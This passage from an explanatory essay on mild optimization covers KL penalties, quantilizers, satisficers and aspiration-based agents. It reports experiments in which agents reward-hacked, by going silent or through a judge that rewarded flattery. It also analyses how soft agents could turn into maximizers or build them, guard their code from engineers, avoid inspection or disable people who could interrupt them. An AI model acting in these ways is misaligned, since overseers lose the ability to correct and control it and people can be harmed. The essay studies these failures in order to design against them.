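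Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive another model rated the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Mixtral played the student and provided the base distribution for the teacher. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each conversation, either 10 or 20 nats.

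The agents learned to say nothing, which usually led the student to say nothing too. They used most of their budget early in the conversation to establish this pattern, and continuing it used almost none. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85 percent.

A budget of 10 nats would allow an agent to always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The base model apparently made this simple behavior more likely than it is among real teachers, and the agent exploited that. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal predictor.

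This result complicates the choice between modeling uncertainty and using soft constraints. A predictor that is properly uncertain about people gives some probability to things they would never do, which weakens a KL penalty that uses it as the base distribution. Cohen and colleagues propose being pessimistic about the base distribution too. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its credible models gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a human for help. If even one credible model gives an action zero probability, any finite KL limit then rules that action out. They couldn't test this because they knew of no practical way to approximate it for a language model.

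### Finding the errors before optimizing

The effect of a soft constraint also depends on whether the proxy's errors are in rare or common behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with an exact calculation for a system with five possible outputs and two possible proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
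| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base distribution has an average true reward of 0.31. When the KL rule uses proxy A, true reward rises to about 0.67 as $\beta$ increases, then falls to 0.40 at $\beta = 20$. The rule first favors output c, which is good, and then outputs d and e, which the proxy overrates. With proxy B, true reward falls from the start because the proxy overrates the most common output.

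A quantilizer follows the same pattern. With proxy A, it gets 0.79 when $q$ is 0.2, but only 0.36 when $q$ is 0.04. With proxy B, it gets zero when $q$ is 0.5, because it always chooses output a.

Modeling uncertainty works well here only if the uncertainty is about the right outputs. Suppose a Bayesian agent believes that any output with a base probability below 5 percent has an even chance of being worthless, and otherwise trusts the proxy's scores. With proxy A, the agent chooses output c and gets 0.90, which is more than either soft rule gets. With proxy B, it chooses output a and gets nothing. When the proxy is wrong about common outputs, it doesn't help to distrust rare outputs or to stay close to common ones.

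A modest sample of ordinary outputs would reveal Proxy B's problem, though, because its correlation with true reward under the base distribution is −0.43. Proxy A's correlation is 0.93, and its worst errors affect only 4 percent of outputs, so designers could easily approve it after checking ordinary outputs and discover its problem only after optimizing.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose looking for such errors in the outputs that optimization is likely to produce. Experts can check only a limited number of outputs, and developers often choose them from the base model's usual outputs. Their method, *envelope sampling*, favors outputs that would become common under at least one plausible version of the true reward. Experts label these outputs, and developers use the labels to correct the automated judge before they train the model against it.

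In the paper's simplified model, 1,000 bad outputs together make up 0.1 percent of what the base model produces, the judge overrates all of them, and each expert label corrects only the output it applies to. If the judge gives bad outputs 1 point more than good ones and $\beta$ is 15, even 1.8 million labels on ordinary outputs would probably leave enough errors for the trained model to produce bad outputs more than 97 percent of the time. About 20,000 labels chosen by envelope sampling would very probably correct every error.

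Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on clinical notes and on a task where the judge rewarded flattery. Correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with ordinary outputs did not. Both cases included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone wasn't enough, and the improvement came from better information about the judge's errors. But because the penalty was always present, the experiments don't show whether better information would make it safe to remove.

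## Whether a soft optimizer would choose to stay soft

In the experiments with KL penalties, researchers chose the strength of the penalty and the model couldn't change it. A more capable system might be able to rewrite its own code or build another system to do its work. Its softness would then last only if it had a reason to stay soft or no way to change.

### Approving of a rule and preferring it

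An agent has *reflective consistency* if it approves of its own way of deciding and would willingly build a successor that decides the same way. It has *reflective stability* if it also prefers its own way of deciding to every alternative. Suppose a tenant will accept any apartment that rents for less than \$1,500. Her rule is consistent because she is happy with it, but it isn't stable because she would be just as happy to hand the search to a broker who always finds the cheapest apartment in the city.

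A maximizer usually has no reason to change its decision rule, because it estimates that no other rule has a higher expected score. The exception is when others treat an agent worse because it maximizes, such as when a rival hides drawbacks in the options it expects a maximizer to choose.

### How a satisficer becomes a maximizer

A satisficer is in the same position as the tenant. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued in 2011 that we should expect a self-improving satisficer to be as dangerous as a maximizer. The argument goes like this:

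1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches its threshold $t$.
2. If it can modify itself, one of its plans is to turn itself into a maximizer of the same score.
3. A maximizer expects at least as high a score as a satisficer in the same situation, because it never passes up a better option.
4. So if the satisficer could reach $t$ by staying as it is, it could also reach $t$ by becoming a maximizer, and it accepts that plan.

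Becoming a maximizer may also be the easiest plan for a satisficer to carry out. If its task is complicated but it can easily rewrite itself, it can do so and leave the task to the resulting maximizer.

Readers objected that accepting a plan is different from wanting it. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change, and its rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan it picks. But one reader described a case where a satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. She can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer, so her rule isn't even reflectively consistent here.

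Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole policy in advance and sticking to it. The policy that meets her target is to refuse the 9 paperclips, as a maximizer would.

Other readers thought Armstrong had defined satisficers badly, and that a proper satisficer has a utility function that stops rising at 9 paperclips. But such an agent is already a maximizer with a capped goal. Like the pink-car system, it would keep working to raise the probability that it has 9 paperclips.

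Eliezer Yudkowsky's "other-izer" problem, described in Arbital's *Other-izing*, is to find a better way of choosing for an agent with limited computing power. The method should be at least reflectively consistent, preferably stable, and ideally adjustable in strength. Satisficing is unsatisfactory even without self-modification. With a threshold of 0.95 and a plan worth 0.98, a satisficer could do something worthless about 3 percent of the time and still meet its target. A *meliorizer*, which replaces its current policy only with a better one, avoids this waste. But it isn't stable either, since becoming a maximizer may look like an improvement.

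### The quantilizer's limit

Suppose people in the agent's position would build a maximizer one time in a million. Unlike a satisficer, a 0.01-quantilizer with their behavior as its base distribution can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as it is under that distribution, so it builds a maximizer at most one time in 10,000.

But the quantilizer's rule doesn't exclude building a maximizer. The rule ranks actions by proxy score, and building a maximizer probably ranks near the top, so the agent could randomly draw that action and carry it out. Taylor's bound on average harm still holds, because the hidden cost of building a maximizer includes any harm the maximizer later does. But that cost may be enormous. If a maximizer would do a billion units of harm, building one even once in a million times adds 1,000 to the average hidden cost $k$.

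The limit also depends on how rarely people build maximizers. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. But bad options can be more common than that. If engineers who design planning software build a maximizer 1 percent of the time, and those designs score best, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates them will build one every time.

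*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar worry about using a language model as the base distribution. The model might imitate a good biologist or a deceptive AI system posing as one. The harder the agent selects for unusually capable answers, the more likely it is to find one the model produced by imitating the deceptive system.

The agent might also choose a new value of $q$ for its successor. Suppose people would pick any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Smaller values lead to higher proxy scores, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks a value between 0 and 0.1, or 0.05 on average. If each successor then picks a value between 0 and its own $q$, the average halves every time and reaches about 0.0001 after ten generations. No agent in this series decides to become a maximizer, but the last one nearly is one. If people nearly always left $q$ alone, the drift would be much slower.

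An agent can decline in this way even if it never modifies its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how the agent's true score can fall because its proxy differs from the real objective.

### How the limit wears away

A low probability per choice can become a high one over many choices. If a quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a maximizer each time it acts, it has a 63 percent chance of building at least one within 10,000 actions.

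The limit weakens even faster if the agent can build a maximizer in small steps. Suppose this takes ten steps and people take each step one time in ten, so they would complete the series once in ten billion attempts. If each step fills the best-scoring tenth of the options at that point, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes it and so always completes the series. Over ten choices, quantilizing at $q = 0.1$ can make a series up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it is for people, which exactly offsets the rarity of this one.

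An agent that quantilized over whole plans would complete the series at most once in a billion times. But the same kind of limit also restricts useful work. If a tenfold limit is spread evenly over ten choices, the agent can be only about 26 percent more likely than people to pick any given option at each choice. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that an agent that barely departs from human behavior is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution.

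Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control limits how much time the agent spends in each state of the world, instead of how likely each series of actions is. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later time counting for less, and let $Z_B(s)$ be the same share under the base policy. If hidden penalties depend only on the state and average at most $k$ under the base policy, the agent chooses $\pi$ to maximize

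$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim Z_\pi}[U(s)] - k \cdot \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_B(s)}$$

This is Taylor's worst-case guarantee with states in place of actions, and the ratio doesn't multiply with each new decision. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 0.01, the agent never benefits from making its share of time in any state more than about a hundred times people's share. If people spend a millionth of their time in a world that contains a maximizer, the agent spends at most about a ten-thousandth of its time there, however many steps it takes to reach that world.

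This works only if the description of each state includes whatever makes that state harmful. If a maximizer is running on a distant server and the agent's model of the world doesn't include this, the agent counts the time while the maximizer runs as ordinary.

Under quantilal control, an agent that ranks policies by this guarantee also has a reason to stay soft, because maximizing the raw score would do badly by that measure. Similarly, an agent that judged whole strategies by Taylor's worst case would prefer quantilizing to maximizing, though it might regret its draw after seeing it. But an agent that only runs the sampling procedure and otherwise cares about the proxy score has no reason to stay soft.

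### Softness as a belief, a value or a constraint

An agent may be soft because of what it believes. The Bayesian agent described earlier, for example, saw a 10 percent chance of a rival learning its strategy and drew from the top 14 actions. It expected to do much worse by maximizing, so it would refuse to become a maximizer and might even give something up to bind itself to its rule. If its estimate fell to 1 percent, it would draw from only the top four or five actions. That is the right response if its beliefs are accurate, but if it wrongly concludes that no rival will learn its strategy, it stops being soft when it most needs to be.

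Designers could instead make the agent value softness for its own sake, so that it stays soft whatever it believes. But if the agent maximizes the probability that it stays soft, then, as in the pink car example, it has a reason to guard its code and keep engineers away from it. It would even resist designers who had found a better proxy and wanted it to optimize harder. If the agent instead pursues softness only mildly, it will accept some risk of losing it. So this approach needs a stable form of mild optimization to begin with.

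Training can apparently give a system a disposition to stop, though the evidence is indirect. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their own instructions, test the results and declare themselves finished. Each model had nine runs, three with a prompt to improve itself, three with a prompt to make itself happier and three with a prompt to do whatever it liked. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 percent. Stopping generally depended more on the model than on the prompt. But a model may stop editing because it finds nothing left to improve, so the experiment doesn't show that any of these models would turn down a higher score.

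Softness can also be an outside constraint, like the KL penalty in language model training. Cohen and colleagues note that using this penalty means giving up the best policies to avoid catastrophic ones. An agent that cares only about the score would prefer to remove the penalty.

An agent that fully accepts the penalty may still get around it if the penalty covers only its own actions. Suppose $\beta$ is 100 and people would build a car-painting maximizer one time in a million. Building one for certain carries a single penalty of 0.138. The machine then scores 0.9999 on every car, while the agent would average 0.969 per car after penalties if it painted them itself, so the machine is worth building if there are at least five cars to paint. An agent following the full KL rule builds it 19 percent of the time for four cars, 84 percent for five and 99 percent for six, and the machine then locks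 every car in a vault. A quantilizer that made this decision once would keep to its limit however many cars there were.

Designers could penalize the agent for its machines' actions as well as its own, but they would then have to define which later events count as the agent's doing. That is hard because even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a target.

### Agents that aim for a target

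A satisficer can turn into a maximizer because no score is too high for it. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong considers an agent that wants its expected score to fall within a range. Suppose three actions score 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected score between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. Always taking the higher score gives an average of 8.33, which is too high. Taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0 gives an average of 5. Choosing by any consistent ranking of the three actions gives an average outside the range, so the agent would miss its target if it maximized a utility function that ranks them without ties.

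This agent has no reason to become a maximizer of the score, but it isn't stable in general. If the scores are 0, 4 and 11, the circular policy still averages 5. But an agent that learns it must choose between 0 and 4 can't get above 4, so it has a reason to bind itself to the policy beforehand. The agent may also avoid information when it expects a score within its range. An inspection of its work, for example, might move its estimate back outside that range.

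The more serious problem is that a moderate average doesn't require moderate actions. Suppose the pink-car agent must keep the probability of success between 0.94 and 0.96. It can use the sprayer, which succeeds with probability 0.95. It can also toss a fair coin to decide whether to paint one coat by hand or lock the car in the vault, and its overall probability of success is still almost exactly 0.95. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent can fail this way, by mixing an extreme policy with an inefficient one.

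Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, try to make a usable design out of this idea. Jobst Heitzig, one of the paper's authors, leads a project on agents that have *aspirations* instead of a quantity to maximize. An aspiration is a set of acceptable expected results, such as ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. With a single quantity to control, the agent works as follows:

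1. It calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method its designers like, including one that favors safe actions.
3. If that action alone would miss the target, the agent mixes it with another action that errs in the opposite direction.
4. After acting, it gives itself a new target for the remaining steps, chosen so that the overall expectation still comes out right.

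If the agent aims to buy one apple on average and the shop sells only packs of three, the agent meets that target by buying a pack one time in three, though it never buys exactly one apple.

The work of preparing a task grows linearly with the number of possible state transitions, so the agent doesn't have to search through whole plans. The range of acceptable totals can also shrink as the agent carries a target forward. An agent that starts with only a lower limit may therefore end up with an upper limit too, and stop being a satisficer. Dima and colleagues point out that it then avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. This is the opposite of what Armstrong feared, but it results from the algorithm, not the agent's preferences.

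Usually, many policies meet a given target, and the safety of the design depends on how the agent chooses among them. Dima and colleagues suggest criteria such as how closely the agent follows a default policy and how unpredictable it could make its surroundings if it tried. They advise against minimizing any such measure, because these measures can be misspecified too. The agent therefore still needs a soft rule, and they propose that it choose actions at random, with lower probability for those that do worse on these measures.

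Aspirations also don't make a goal harmless. An agent that must produce exactly a trillion paperclips may still have reason to disable anyone who could interrupt it. Members of Heitzig's project have replied that the system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and that aspirations may be necessary for safety but are not a complete plan for it. The algorithm doesn't rule out delegation either. The agent could meet its target by building a machine that maximizes the probability of exactly a trillion paperclips, a problem the project has so far set aside.

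Later work in the same line again gives the agent a quantity to increase. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that softly maximizes people's ability to reach their own goals, with extra weight on protecting those who have little power left. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar objective that combines this ability across people, goals and time. Such an objective helps the agent choose among acceptable actions, which a target alone does not do. But it is also another proxy, and how far the agent can safely increase it depends on how much it leaves out.

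### The designer's reasons and the agent's

The designer's reasons for softness may differ from the agent's. In the earlier example with scores of unknown reliability, an agent certain of its belief about the errors did better by maximizing if the belief was true and by quantilizing if it was false.

Suppose a designer builds 100 such agents and expects 80 of them to have the false belief, but can't tell which ones. They average about 1.1 if they all maximize and about 1.4 if they all quantilize, so she should make them soft. Each agent shares her goal and differs from her only in being certain that its own belief is correct, so it expects to do worse by quantilizing.

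The designer must also consider how much softness would limit the agent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that using satisficers and quantilizers is unlikely to add enough safety to justify restricting all of an agent's planning and execution. A designer could accept the case for softness in principle and still prefer another safeguard, such as training the agent to ignore the distant future.

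A critic may correctly object that this only moves the maximizing up a level, since the designer maximizes expected utility when she chooses a soft agent. That fits the proof that a Bayesian should maximize, because the proof uses the beliefs of whoever is choosing. But it matters who maximizes, because a designer who compares three designs selects only weakly for errors in her own estimates. If the designs are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the optimizer's curse inflates her estimate of the winner by 0.85 standard deviations on average, compared with about 4.9 for an AI system that searched a million designs for its successor. Moving the choice up a level therefore helps as long as the chooser at that level searches less hard or knows something the agent doesn't.

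The agent could also come to share the designer's reason. Suppose it learns that it is one of the 100 and accepts that its certainty is no better founded than the others'. If it can work out what the mistake might be, it should correct its beliefs and maximize cautiously. If it can't, it has the same reason to quantilize as its designer, and would approve of the rule she gave it. It would also have reason to let her change $q$ later, since she may learn how reliable such agents are before it does.
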